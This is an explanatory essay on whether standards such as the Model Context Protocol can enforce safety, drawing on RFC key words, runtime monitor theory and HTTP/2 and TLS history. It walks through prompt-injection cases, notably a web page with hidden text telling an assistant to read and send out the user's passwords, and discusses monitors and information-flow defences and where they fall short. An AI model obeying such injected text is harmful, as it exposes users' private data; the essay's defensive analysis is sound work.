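# Can interoperability standards enforce safety, or only recommend it?

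## What MUST, SHOULD and MAY mean, and whom a specification binds

An interoperability standard is a set of rules that lets programs from different makers work together. A browser from one company can load a page from another company's server because both companies built their software to the same specifications, the documents that define how each side has to behave. Most of a specification's rules concern the form and order of messages. Some concern safety, such as rules that software has to encrypt the connection, refuse an expired certificate, or ask the user before switching on the camera. A specification's implementers are the people and companies who write or run the software. Software conforms if it satisfies the requirements, whether or not anyone has tested it.

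In the last few years engineers have begun to write specifications of this kind for AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software. Agents need a common way to reach files, databases and websites, and the most widely used standard for this is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. Its safety rules use the capitalised words MUST, SHOULD and MAY, as internet specifications have for decades. People have disagreed since before AI agents existed about how much these words make software safer.

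### One tool call

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of program in an exchange: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application that the user runs, such as a coding assistant. It starts a client for each outside service, and each client communicates with exactly one server. The server is the program that offers data or tools. A tool is a function the model can invoke, such as looking up the weather, querying a database or reading a file. Few developers need to write the message handling themselves, because they can use a ready-made library called a software development kit (SDK). With the SDK in Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK*, a complete server fits in a single file.

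Suppose that a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The model picks a tool that fetches pages, and the client sends the server a "tools/call" message with the tool's name and its arguments, here the page's address. The server returns the page's text, in which the page's author has hidden a sentence, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI model to open the file where the user keeps passwords. The model receives the user's request and the page together, as text, and it may treat the sentence from this outside source as an instruction, which engineers call prompt injection. If it does, it selects a file-reading tool, the client sends a second "tools/call" message that retrieves the passwords, and a third could send them to a stranger.

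Both messages are well formed. Each contains a tool's name, its arguments and some data about the client and the protocol version, but nothing that shows whether the user or the web page prompted the call.

Several rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) might have stopped the second call. The most direct are that a human SHOULD always be able to deny a tool call and that clients SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. A user who saw the password file's path in a confirmation box would probably have refused. The main security MUSTs apply to servers, which have to validate inputs, control access and sanitise outputs. Good access control might have kept the password file out of reach, although Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, reports that file tools frequently expose more of the disk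 than they need to. The page-fetching server might have removed the hidden sentence if its developer had a reliable way to tell an instruction from ordinary prose. How much protection these rules give therefore depends largely on what a SHOULD obliges the host's maker to do, and on what happens to a server developer who disregards a MUST.

### The requirement words

The terms MUST, SHOULD and MAY come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that develops many of the internet's core protocols and publishes them in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (RFC 1122; Braden, 1989) set out what every computer attached to the internet had to do, and defined the three capitalised words. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a requirement that an implementer may ignore for valid reasons in particular circumstances,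 after understanding the implications and weighing the case. MAY marks an optional item, which one vendor might include because its market requires it and another might leave out.

Braden also used these words to grade software. A program that fails even one MUST of a protocol it implements is not compliant. A program that satisfies every MUST is "unconditionally compliant" if it also satisfies every SHOULD, and "conditionally compliant" if it does not. On that scale, an AI application that met all of MCP's MUSTs but never asked its user for permission would still be conditionally compliant.

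*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, or RFC 2119 (Bradner, 1997), gathered the definitions from several RFCs, nearly unchanged, into one short document that any later specification could cite. An implementer who departs from a SHOULD has to understand the full implications and weigh them carefully first. That is a stronger demand than a suggestion, but the definition does not oblige anyone to write the reason down or show it to anybody. The maker of an AI application might drop the confirmation step because users complained about the interruptions, and the maker decides whether that is a valid reason. One RFC author's blog post, *You MUST/SHOULD/MAY be Joking* (2008), recommends avoiding SHOULD and writing "MUST do A unless Y occurs" instead. An outsider can often find out whether Y occurred, but can rarely find out how carefully a company's engineers weighed the implications.

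Bradner wanted authors to use the strong words sparingly, for rules that programs need in order to interoperate or rules that limit behaviour that could cause harm. Bradner's example of the second kind is a limit on retransmissions. Retransmission means resending data that seems to have gone missing, and it can choke a network. Braden's list contains a rule of the same kind. Computers on a local network find each other's hardware addresses by sending out a question, and their software MUST include a mechanism that stops it from repeating the same question at a high rate. The recommended maximum is one per second for each destination. A machine without the mechanism would still get its answers, so the rule is there to protect everyone else on the network.

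Safety has thus been a recognised ground for a MUST for as long as the word has had its formal meaning. Using one to protect users in an agent protocol does not stretch that meaning very far, although both early examples concern damage to a shared network rather than harm to users. Bradner also said that specifications must not use these words to impose a particular method on implementers where interoperability does not need it. A MUST that users be able to refuse a tool call looks acceptable under this restriction, but a MUST for one design of dialog box does not. Model Context Protocol keeps well within the restriction, since it mandates no specific way of involving the user.

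Bradner warns that the security effects of ignoring a MUST or a SHOULD "may be very subtle". Because most implementers were not part of the discussions behind a specification, he says its authors should explain what goes wrong. The warning is quite relevant to agents. A developer who gets the message format wrong tends to find out on the first day, because the other program cannot read the message, but the assistant in the example would have summarised pages correctly until someone put a harmful sentence on one of them.

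The capitals caused confusion because Bradner had written only that the words are "often capitalized". Twenty years later, Leiba (2017) specified in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, or RFC 8174, that the words carry their defined meaning only in capitals and keep their normal English sense in lower case. Leiba added that much normative text, meaning text that sets a requirement rather than explaining or advising, does not use the key words but is still normative.

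Counting capitalised key words is therefore a poor way to measure how much a specification requires. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent requirements without using a key word, and it uses a lower-case "must" in the line that tells servers to respect security constraints. A lawyer or an auditor could argue about what those lines oblige anyone to do. The tools page alone lists security requirements under a capitalised MUST, so Syed's working draft dated June 2026 is wrong to state that the MCP specification has no normative security requirements. The claim is more understandable as a complaint about substance, since a developer told to "implement proper access controls" can't tell from that line whether the controls are proper.

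### Must implement and must use

All of these words apply to the maker of software. *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (RFC 3365; Schiller, 2002) explains why the person who runs the software is in a different position.

In April 1995, when governments restricted the export of strong encryption, engineers at an IETF meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, considered whether internet standards should support the weak, exportable kind. They decided overwhelmingly to standardise the best security available, regardless of national policies. Over the following years, the IETF extended this into a general doctrine that all its protocols should operate securely. Some participants objected that their protocol was only for protected environments, such as a company network with no outside connection. Schiller answered that software built for such environments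 ends up on the open internet, and by the time anyone notices, it is too late to add security.

But Schiller accepted part of the objection. Inside a real enclave, security processing may slow things down for no benefit, and it is reasonable to let people turn it off. This is the reason for the distinction between "must implement" and "must use". The maker must build in the security feature so that it is available when needed, but whoever deploys the software decides whether to run it. Schiller called the deployer the "end user" and admitted that the term was fuzzy, since it covers anyone who deploys the technology, up to an entire enterprise.

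This distinction considerably weakens the protection in the example. If MCP raised its confirmation rule from SHOULD to MUST, in Schiller's sense, the assistant's maker would have to build a confirmation box but could add a setting that approves every call without asking the user. A user tired of clicking, or an employer who wants the work done overnight, could switch that setting on. When the page with the hidden sentence arrived, the assistant would read the password file, and the maker would still have conformed to the specification. Preventing this would require a rule about use, and a standards body has even less control over users than over makers.

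A feature's default, the setting that applies if nobody changes it, falls between building the feature and using it. Schiller does not specify a default for security, referring in one paragraph to end users who disable it and in the next to end users who enable it. Braden had been more definite about the trailer protocol, a networking technique of the 1980s that rearranged data to save copying and could lose packets if only one side supported it. Braden wrote that software MAY use the protocol, but that the default configuration MUST disable it if the software does not negotiate its use with each destination. A default is part of the product, so a rule about defaults still addresses the maker, and it affects every user who never opens the settings. Makers do not always follow such rules. Braden noted that marketing considerations had led some vendors to ship non-standard defaults that accommodated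 other people's faulty software, but could only urge those vendors to stop.

The split between maker and user also fits agents less neatly than it fitted the software of 2002. One of the Model Context Protocol's design principles is that servers should be extremely easy to build. Someone who writes a one-file server to give an assistant access to a folder is both implementer and end user, and is unlikely to have studied the specification. They do study the SDK, or at least copy from it, so if a requirement is built into the SDK, they comply without knowing the requirement exists. This works for message formats but much less well for access control, because a library's developers cannot know which folders a stranger's tool should reach.

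### No standards police

The IETF does not penalise developers who ignore a MUST; it has no inspectors and imposes no fines. Schiller started from the fact that the internet has no central authority to run or secure it. *There Are No Standards Police* (Nottingham, 2024) takes its title from engineers' stock reply to newcomers who expect such an authority. It says that adoption is voluntary and that no one can penalise an implementer for violating a MUST.

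Nottingham, who has long taken part in this work, defends voluntary adoption. For every successful protocol, hundreds of specifications never caught on, and voluntary adoption sorts the useful ones from the rest. If publication alone made a document binding, companies and governments would fight far harder over its contents, and the process would have to become much more burdensome. Competition law is another reason to keep adoption voluntary. Rival companies can work together in a standards body without attracting the attention of competition authorities as long as they follow certain rules, and one of the most important is that they do not force anyone to adopt the standard. A standards body that began to fine people might well lose this legal protection, which it needs to exist.

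RFC 9518, Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, is the fullest account of the limits on what standards can enforce, though it gives the author's own view and not an IETF consensus. It is about the concentration of internet services in a few companies, but its argument also applies to safety. XMPP is a chat protocol designed to let a user of one service write to a user of any other, as with email. Many of the largest services that adopted it used the parts that helped them build a product but never let their users write to people on other services, and XMPP's designers could do nothing about it. A standards body also achieves little by withholding approval from a protocol it dislikes, since companies can deploy the protocol anyway.

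One large exception, according to Nottingham, is that a legislature can make a standard compulsory even though its authors cannot. Nottingham adds that implementers have few options when nearly everyone they want to reach expects them to follow a standard. Anyone who wants a working website, for example, has to meet browsers' requirements.

Engineers joke about all this in the official RFC series, usually in documents dated 1 April. In *Further Key Words for Use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (RFC 6919), Barnes, Kent and Rescorla (2013) proposed the phrase "MUST (BUT WE KNOW YOU WON'T)" for security mechanisms that a specification needs to pass formal review but that implementers will find too inconvenient to build. Their example takes a genuine requirement to support a particular login method and adds, in parentheses, that developers will not comply because their encryption library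 lacks a function the method depends on. Another proposed phrase, "REALLY SHOULD NOT", marks dangerous behaviour that could not be forbidden outright because some important vendor still does it.

*Establishing the Protocol Police* (RFC 8962; Grover and colleagues, 2021) satirically creates a police force for internet protocols and directs all reports of violations to /dev/null, where a Unix computer discards data. Its one serious-looking penalty is that all other networks SHALL drop traffic to and from offenders, but this is just another capitalised requirement, and Grover and colleagues expect some networks to disobey it. *Internet Protocol Police (IPP)* (Beard, Art and Alvestrand, 2026) adds a schedule of punishments that starts with a raised eyebrow. These satires are decent evidence that the people who write MUST into specifications know they cannot enforce it, though weak evidence of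 how often implementers ignore the rules.

### Lever or record

Two positions follow from this history, and they lead to different expectations about agent protocols.

On the first view, a specification's wording can change what vendors build. A MUST puts a feature into products that would otherwise lack it, and gives customers, auditors and courts a text to point to. Specifications do use it to change existing practice. Braden conceded in RFC 1122 that most implementations of 1989 failed its requirements, some in minor ways and some in major ones, and he included many of the rules because an earlier implementer had made the wrong choice. Someone who holds this view would want MCP's confirmation rule to be a MUST, and would expect at least some makers of AI applications to change their products as a result.

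On the second view, the wording only records what implementers already accept. Nottingham (2026) comes close to this in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards*, writing that "there is very little power expressed in standards themselves". The power comes from implementing a technology or declining to, and companies that control an operating system or a browser have the most of it. Nottingham recalls an engineer from a very large technology company who publicly declared that its product would not implement a specification, clearly implying that the working group should not bother to adopt it. If that is typical, strong rules that inconvenience important implementers rarely get published as MUSTs, and the joke's "REALLY SHOULD NOT" fairly describes how the wording comes about. MCP's confirmation rule would then be a SHOULD because the makers of AI applications want agents that can work unattended,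 and changing it to a MUST would make applications non-conforming without adding confirmation boxes.

The positions are more compatible than they look, because the same sentence can describe what one party already does and constrain another. Nottingham observes that browser makers mostly use standards documents to write down what their browsers do. For the owner of a website, the same text is close to law, since a page that departs from it may not work. The question therefore has to be asked separately for each rule, considering who wrote it, who has to obey it, and who would notice if they did not.

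High conformance with a MUST is weak evidence that the wording changed what implementers did, because authors may have written MUST only where everybody already agreed. Rules that burden implementers are better evidence. Such a rule may have spread after its wording became stricter, which would suggest that the wording had an effect, or software may have ignored it for years until a browser maker, a card network or a government gave implementers a reason to follow it.

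## What a protocol can check: the theory of enforceable rules

A browser maker or a bank can give implementers a reason to follow a rule only if it can detect violations. Long before AI agents existed, computer scientists worked out which rules one program can check while another runs. Several of the rules people most want agents to follow cannot be checked this way.

### What a monitor can enforce

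Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that monitor the steps of a running program and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a monitor has access to the program's past steps and its next one, but not to later steps or to what the program would have done with different input.

Researchers call the record of a single run a trace. A trace property is the set of traces that a rule allows, and a program satisfies the rule if every trace it can produce belongs to that set. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a rule only under three conditions. First, whether a trace is allowed must not depend on other runs. Second, once a run has become unacceptable, no later step may make it acceptable again, because the program might stop before taking that step. Third, a run that breaks the rule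 must do so after a finite number of steps, because otherwise there would be no point at which the monitor could know to halt it.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. Formally, a trace property P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P, so a violation always occurs at a definite point in the trace. This technical sense of "safety" includes some rules about the order of entries in a log and excludes many rules that protect people.

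One of Schneider's example rules forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether a read has happened. Under this rule, the assistant that obeyed a hidden sentence on a web page could still have opened the password file, but the monitor would have blocked the call that sent the passwords to a stranger.

By contrast, a rule that a seller must eventually provide whatever a customer has paid for is never broken at a definite moment, because however long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver tomorrow. A monitor can stop the seller's software from doing anything else after it takes the money, but it can't make halted software deliver the goods. A seven-day deadline sets a date for the breach, but the monitor still can't prevent it, because halting the software does not stop the clock. Schneider made this point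 about time limits on access to a shared resource. The deadline lets the customer show that the seller failed, but somebody has to act on that afterwards.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to agents whose tool calls cannot be undone. A gate that allows or blocks each call before it takes effect can again enforce only safety properties, and only those it can evaluate with the facts and memory it has. Ray's example of a rule it cannot enforce is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived, but a gate must decide immediately and cannot reverse a payment it has allowed.

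### Rules about more than one run

The rule that would stop prompt injection is roughly "outside text did not influence this action", and it fails the first of Schneider's conditions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the assistant opens the user's calendar. The trace contains the page's text and then the calendar call, but it doesn't show whether a sentence on the page prompted the call or the assistant would have made it anyway. Finding out would require a second run with the same request and that sentence removed from the page.

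Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) gave rules of this kind their name. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. While a trace property allows or forbids single runs, a hyperproperty allows or forbids a whole system based on all the runs it can produce. A limit on the average response time over all runs is a simple example, since whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others. The paper's main example is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with high security clearances have no effect on what users with low clearances can observe.

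For an agent, the same idea applies to trust instead of secrecy. Write u(t) for the user's request in run t and a(t) for the agent's actions. The rule is that for any two runs t and t′, whatever outside text each of them contained,

if u(t) = u(t′), then a(t) = a(t′).

If t and t′ are the same run, the condition holds automatically, so every run complies when taken by itself. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) use this observation in *Local Allow, Global Deny* to prove a theorem about a related rule, that an agent's disclosures may depend only on information that its purpose authorises. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect no breach of such a rule. A more capable monitor does no better, even if it is a language model. Comparing runs can reveal breaches, but because agents behave partly at random, the comparison yields only statistical evidence.

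The formula is also too strict for practical use, because an assistant that replies to emails has to let the emails influence what it writes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares the agent with a reference agent, which has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys outside text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they could not also learn from the reference agent. Suppose Alice has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected "send your calendar" then gains the attacker nothing, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same reply. An injected request for a password reset code does gain the attacker something if the assistant obeys it. Dongol proved or refuted this kind of security for 25 small example agents, using computer-checked proofs. The definition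 only works for agents that fix their plan before they read any outside text. It also still compares runs, so a bank or server that sees only one exchange cannot apply it.

### Two rules for an agent that pays

One rule a protocol can check is "no payment above 200 euros without a valid signature". A digital signature is a number that software computes from a document and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The rule is broken at a definite moment, such as when a payment of 201 euros goes out with no signature or an invalid one. A payment company can run the check itself with the amount, the signature and the public key, without trusting the agent or its maker.

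An agent could get round this rule with two payments of 150 euros. One of Ray's examples prevents this with a cap on each recipient's total for the day, which requires a running total and a trusted clock. The cap is still a safety property. Ray contrasts it with a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Deciding whether a message contains personal information takes judgement, so the monitor has to rely on a classifier that makes mistakes. A stricter setting misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless messages. A fair number of useful rules can probably be checked, but only with some errors.

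"The user understood what was approved" is unenforceable for a different reason. Two users may look at the same screen for the same number of seconds and press the same button, and the resulting messages will be identical even if only one of them read it. Comparing more runs would not help, because the difference does not appear in any trace. Researchers can question users in an experiment, but the payment company receives only the click.

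A protocol can check facts closely related to understanding, such as whether an approval covered the exact action. Dongol shows why an exact match matters. Suppose Alice approves sending an email, but the approval permits the next email whatever its contents. An injected instruction can use up her approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply she meant to send. If the approval covers the exact arguments, the injected call goes through only if it would send the reply Alice approved. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data and the reply were the same, but this is a much smaller leak.

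### Where the check sits

A check does little good if the party it should restrain can skip it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) considered this problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to reach data, a program or a device with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

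Anderson used these requirements to reject a commercial system of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that confinement turned off, even when working for a user, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse.

The host is the natural place for a reference monitor in an MCP agent because every call to a server goes through it. The page-fetching server in the example handled only its own call and could not detect that the assistant then read a password file. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes such a monitor, which suspends the call, computes the state the call would lead to, and then either lets the tool run or blocks it and returns the reason to the agent.

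A monitor in the host can meet Anderson's requirements against a web page with a hidden sentence, but not against the host's maker, who can leave the monitor out or switch it off. The operator of a server cannot tell whether the maker has done so. Anderson saw the same weakness in military networks, where computers accepted each other's messages on the "questionable basis" that the other machine was secure.

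Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) reached a related conclusion about reliability in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argued that some functions need the knowledge of the applications at the two ends, and that the network can supply only an incomplete version, which may still be worth having for speed. Their example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The data may be damaged on either disk, in either computer's memory or on the network. However good the network is, the receiving program still has to read the finished copy back from its disk, compute a checksum (a short number that almost certainly changes if the data does) and compare it with the original's.

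Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had relied on a network that checked every packet on each hop between gateways. One gateway developed a fault and swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data in its memory, where no check applied. The swaps corrupted source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

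The argument's discussion of receipts is the part most relevant to agents. The ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, sent a receipt when each message was delivered, but applications made little use of these receipts. They needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message, which only the application there could provide. Similarly, a protocol can confirm that a message marked "approved" has arrived, but only the host has a record of whether it displayed a confirmation box.

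The comparison is imperfect because the people at both ends of a file transfer want the file to arrive intact, whereas the host's maker may want to skip the confirmation. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors treats trust as an important criterion for deciding where to put a function. For approvals, knowledge and trust favor different places, because the host has the information but the counterparty has the motive to check it.

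### Four classes of rule

How a breach comes to light, and to whom, gives four classes of rule.

Some rules are self-enforcing. Breaking them makes the exchange fail, so nobody has to decide to punish the violator. For example, a client that puts a tool's name in the wrong field gets an error instead of a web page.

A rule is refusable if the counterparty can see the breach and decline to continue. A bank's computers could process an unsigned payment, so the bank has to choose to reject it. Similarly, a browser could load a site whose certificate has expired. Enforcing such rules depends on someone being willing to turn business away.

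Other rules are provable: signed records can establish a breach later. Suppose a user signs an instruction to book a hotel room for at most 150 euros, and the company that operates the agent signs a booking for 180. The hotel never receives the instruction, so it has no reason to refuse the booking. Anyone who later holds both documents can show that the operator exceeded its authority. Public logs of website certificates use a similar idea. However, an operator that promised to delete a file can sign a false statement that it did so and keep a copy. Proof is also of little use without a court, card network or other body to take it to.

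No one outside a system can see whether it follows the remaining rules. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003), published as RFC 3514 on 1 April, is a well-known engineering joke about this problem. It makes the one unused bit in the header of an internet packet a mark of evil intent. Attack programs MUST set the bit to 1. Firewalls MUST drop incoming packets that have the bit set and MUST NOT drop packets that do not. The security considerations warn that everything depends on the bit being set properly. A laboratory could test whether firewalls obey their half of the specification, but even if every firewall passed, the network would be no safer, because attackers could leave the bit unset.

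Like the evil bit, a field in a "tools/call" message stating that the user had approved the call would depend on the sender's honesty, though it would mark good behavior rather than bad. A careless host would fill it in even if the user hadn't approved the call, and the server couldn't tell. The server also can't tell whether a client follows MCP's rule that clients SHOULD show users a tool's inputs.

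Designers can sometimes move a rule from one class to another. If the hotel received the user's signed instruction along with the booking, the price limit would become refusable. Approval is harder to move. A server could refuse any call without a signature from the user's own phone, but that would enforce only that the phone signed, which is just part of what the approval rule is for. A tester can sometimes partly check a rule that a counterparty can't, by running the same agent many times with and without hidden instructions and comparing the results.

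### When refusal is enough

A small model shows how much refusal it takes to change an implementer's mind. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the maker of an agent saves 10 by ignoring a rule, and its dealings with all its partners together are worth 100. Let r be the share of partners, weighted by their business, who refuse agents that break the rule, and p the chance of a penalty of 400, through a court or a contract. A maker who cares only about expected cost complies if

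100r + 400p > 10.

| Partners who refuse | Chance of paying 400 | Expected cost of breaking the rule | Saving | The maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 5 | 10 | breaks the rule |
| 20% | none | 20 | 10 | complies |
| none | 2% | 8 | 10 | breaks the rule |
| 5% | 2% | 5 + 8 = 13 | 10 | complies |

Refusal by 5% of partners is not enough to make a maker comply, and neither is a 2% chance of a penalty, but the two together are. For agent protocols, this means that neither refusal nor the law needs to be strong if both exist. For an invisible rule, the share of partners that refuse (r) is zero and the chance of a penalty (p) is close to zero, so the maker keeps what it saves by not complying, however the specification words the rule. For a self-enforcing rule, every partner refuses, so r is 1.

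The model assumes that partners never refuse a maker who complies. If their check is crude, and 12% of them mistakenly refuse compliant agents while 20% refuse noncompliant ones, the maker loses 10 + 12 = 22 by complying and 20 by breaking the rule, so the maker breaks the rule. Deterrence depends on the difference between the two refusal rates, so a rule that relies on a fallible classifier is harder to enforce than the share of refusing partners suggests.

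Refusing agents that don't comply also costs the partner money, and the loss grows with the share of agents refused. Suppose an online shop earns 100 a year from agents, only 10% of which comply. If it refuses the rest, it loses 90 but avoids fraud worth 9, leaving it 81 worse off. If the shop accounts for 1% of each maker's business, its refusal costs a maker 1, while not complying saves the maker 10. No maker changes anything, so the shop loses 81 without improving compliance. If 95% of agents had already complied, the same policy would have cost the shop less than 5.

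But a partner with 20% of every maker's business can get the makers to comply by refusing to trade with those that don't, because each would lose that 20%. Once they comply, the partner soon regains its trade. This fits Nottingham's observation that companies controlling a browser or an operating system have the most power over standards. Small partners would have to start refusing together, which is hard to organise and, if they are rivals, could raise the competition-law concerns Nottingham described.

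Experience with older protocols supports this. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in the IETF document *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, describe two stable states. In one, most existing software is strict, so new software that breaks the specification fails and its makers fix it. In the other, most software tolerates a fault, so new software has to tolerate it too. Strictness works only if new software is likely to encounter it, and excluding too many implementations can split a protocol's users into groups that cannot communicate, which may be worse than the original fault. Thomson and Schinazi also think early implementations matter most, because later ones copy whatever the early ones accept. This is a reason for agent protocols to be strict while they are young, when those who refuse faulty software still lose little business by it. However, these observations are about faults that show up in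 an exchange, and they offer little hope of enforcing rules whose violations do not show up there.

### When the checkable rule is the wrong rule

All this may push standards bodies towards rules that are easy to check but do not protect people very well. Schneider pointed out that a ban on sending after reading is only as good as its definition of "send", since a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. For agents, one that is easy to overlook is fetching a web address. In one of Dongol's examples, an injected instruction makes the agent fetch an address that contains the user's account number, so the request delivers the number to the attacker. A rule that covers only email would miss this. A weak check can also make people careless, as happened to the programmers who trusted the packet checks between gateways.

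Some policies that a monitor cannot enforce exactly can still be guaranteed, because, as Schneider noted, the monitor can enforce a stricter policy that implies them. It then blocks some harmless actions but still stops the harmful ones. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in a system called FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and carries the labels along as the agent works. One of its policies allows a tool call with real consequences only if the model's context contained no untrusted text when it chose the call. A monitor can check this in a single run. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a standard set of test attacks.

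Enforcing these rules makes agents less useful. An agent that reads one untrusted email may be unable to do anything important afterwards. FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted text where the main model does not read it, so the agent can forward an email without being exposed to its contents. With the policies enforced and GPT-4o as the model, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic design. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive, so FIDES provides a weaker guarantee. It blocks direct leaks, but an observer might still infer something from which tools the agent calls. *PACE* (2026), a more recent enforcement system, also uses noninterference as a standard for comparison without claiming to achieve it.

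Before the agent first reads outside text, Dongol's version of the stricter rule permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Dongol proved that this prevents any extra leak through the contents and order of the agent's messages, provided that the agent has a fixed plan and the injection consists of a single call. An assistant that has to answer an email after reading it could not work under this rule.

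So a checkable rule can be a sound substitute when the concern is outside influence, though it has drawbacks. But both substitutes run inside the agent's own software, where a counterparty cannot see them. Even if a standard required them with a MUST, a server would have no way to refuse a host that left them out.

The reply fails for the requirement that users understand what they approve. The only obvious checkable rule that guarantees this is a ban on purchases, which is Schneider's limiting case of a policy that permits nothing. A payment company can still limit the loss from a misunderstanding. If it caps payments at 200 euros a day across all recipients, a user who approves payments without understanding them loses at most 200 euros that day.

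## Internet standards in the field: which rules spread and which were ignored

If enforcement depends on counterparties that can detect a breach and refuse to continue, the internet rules that spread should be the ones whose breaches counterparties could detect and refuse. Most cases from 30 years of internet standards fit this prediction, though some fit only after a closer look at what the other side could see.

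### Encryption in HTTP/2

HTTP is the protocol browsers use to request web pages. It can run with or without Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the connection and lets the browser check which site it has reached. Addresses that use TLS begin with "https". When the IETF was developing HTTP/2, a faster version, in the years before 2015, many engineers wanted it to require TLS.

The group that wrote HTTP/2 never reached a consensus to make TLS compulsory, so the specification allows unencrypted connections. *TLS in HTTP2* (2015), by Daniel Stenberg, who took part in the discussions, describes the objections. Some participants wanted schools, prisons or antivirus programs to be able to inspect traffic, or wanted airlines to store copies of popular pages on board. Others worried about printers and fridges too weak for encryption, the price of certificates, or the trustworthiness of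 the companies that issue them. The current edition, *RFC 9113* by Thomson and Benfield, still explains how to open an unencrypted connection.

The developers of Firefox and Chrome said they would support only encrypted HTTP/2, and when Stenberg wrote, no released browser supported the unencrypted form. A site that wanted HTTP/2's speed therefore had to offer HTTPS. In *Consider implementing h2c (http/2 over TCP)*, Mark Straver asked Firefox's developers to add the unencrypted form, arguing that unencrypted connections would gain just as much speed. A developer answered that Firefox added new features only for secure connections, and closed the request. Straver asked why standards existed if browser makers ignored them. Another participant replied, correctly, that the RFC lets each implementer decide. When a standard leaves a choice to both sides, the side that controls access to users can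 take away the other's choice.

Unencrypted HTTP/2 did not spread. Thomson and Benfield report that the mechanism for switching an ordinary connection to it was never widely deployed, and they deprecated that mechanism. In Cloudflare's review of 2025, HTTP/2 carried 50% of requests to the company's network, and HTTP/3, a newer version that encrypts by default, carried 21%.

This refusal was easy because it withheld only a speed improvement, and unencrypted sites could keep using the older HTTP/1.1. Browser makers also had a practical motive, which a later commenter on Straver's request explained. Many networks contain proxies, machines that relay web traffic and sometimes alter it. Old proxies would have mishandled HTTP/2 messages they could read, but they pass encrypted traffic along unchanged.

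Encryption has since become normal across the web. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* counts 62,043 HTTPS sites among the top million in 2015 and 658,038 in June 2026, or 80.3% of those that responded. HTTP Archive's *Security*, which uses a different list of sites, reports that 97.3% of mobile homepages used HTTPS in 2025. HTTP/2 explains only part of the increase. HTTP Archive points to browsers that try HTTPS first and often warn users before falling back to an unencrypted connection. Free certificates also removed the objection about price.

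### Retiring old versions of TLS

When browsers declined to support unencrypted HTTP/2, existing sites lost nothing. Retiring an old protocol is harder because people are still using it.

TLS 1.0 dates from 1999 and TLS 1.1 from 2006. Both rely on SHA-1, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a message and is no longer strong enough. An attacker who can perform about 2^77 operations could tamper with the opening of a connection and push both sides towards weaker protection. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (RFC 8996; Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) changed the IETF's rule on using them from SHOULD NOT to MUST NOT. A TLS connection begins with "hello" messages that name a version, and whichever side receives a hello naming an old version MUST now answer with an error and close the connection.

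The document sets a prohibition but is quite lenient about timing. Moriarty and Farrell acknowledge that some systems support nothing newer and that following the new rule will cut them off. They let operators weigh the security risks against the cost of upgrading when "deciding how quickly to adopt the recommendations".

In October 2018, more than two years before the RFC appeared, the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge all announced that they would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020. Hardly any of their users still depended on either version. Google's *Modernizing Transport Security* (2018) put the two versions at 0.5% of Chrome's HTTPS connections, and Mozilla's *Removing Old Versions of TLS* (2018) put TLS 1.1 at 0.1% of Firefox's. But DigiCert (2018), a company that sells certificates, cited a survey of 150,000 HTTPS sites in which 88% still supported TLS 1.0.

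The IETF's work had some influence on the browser makers. Google mentioned that the working group had adopted a draft against the old versions of TLS, and that TLS 1.0 no longer met the card industry's security standard. But the browser makers made their decision before the final MUST NOT, so it cannot have been the cause.

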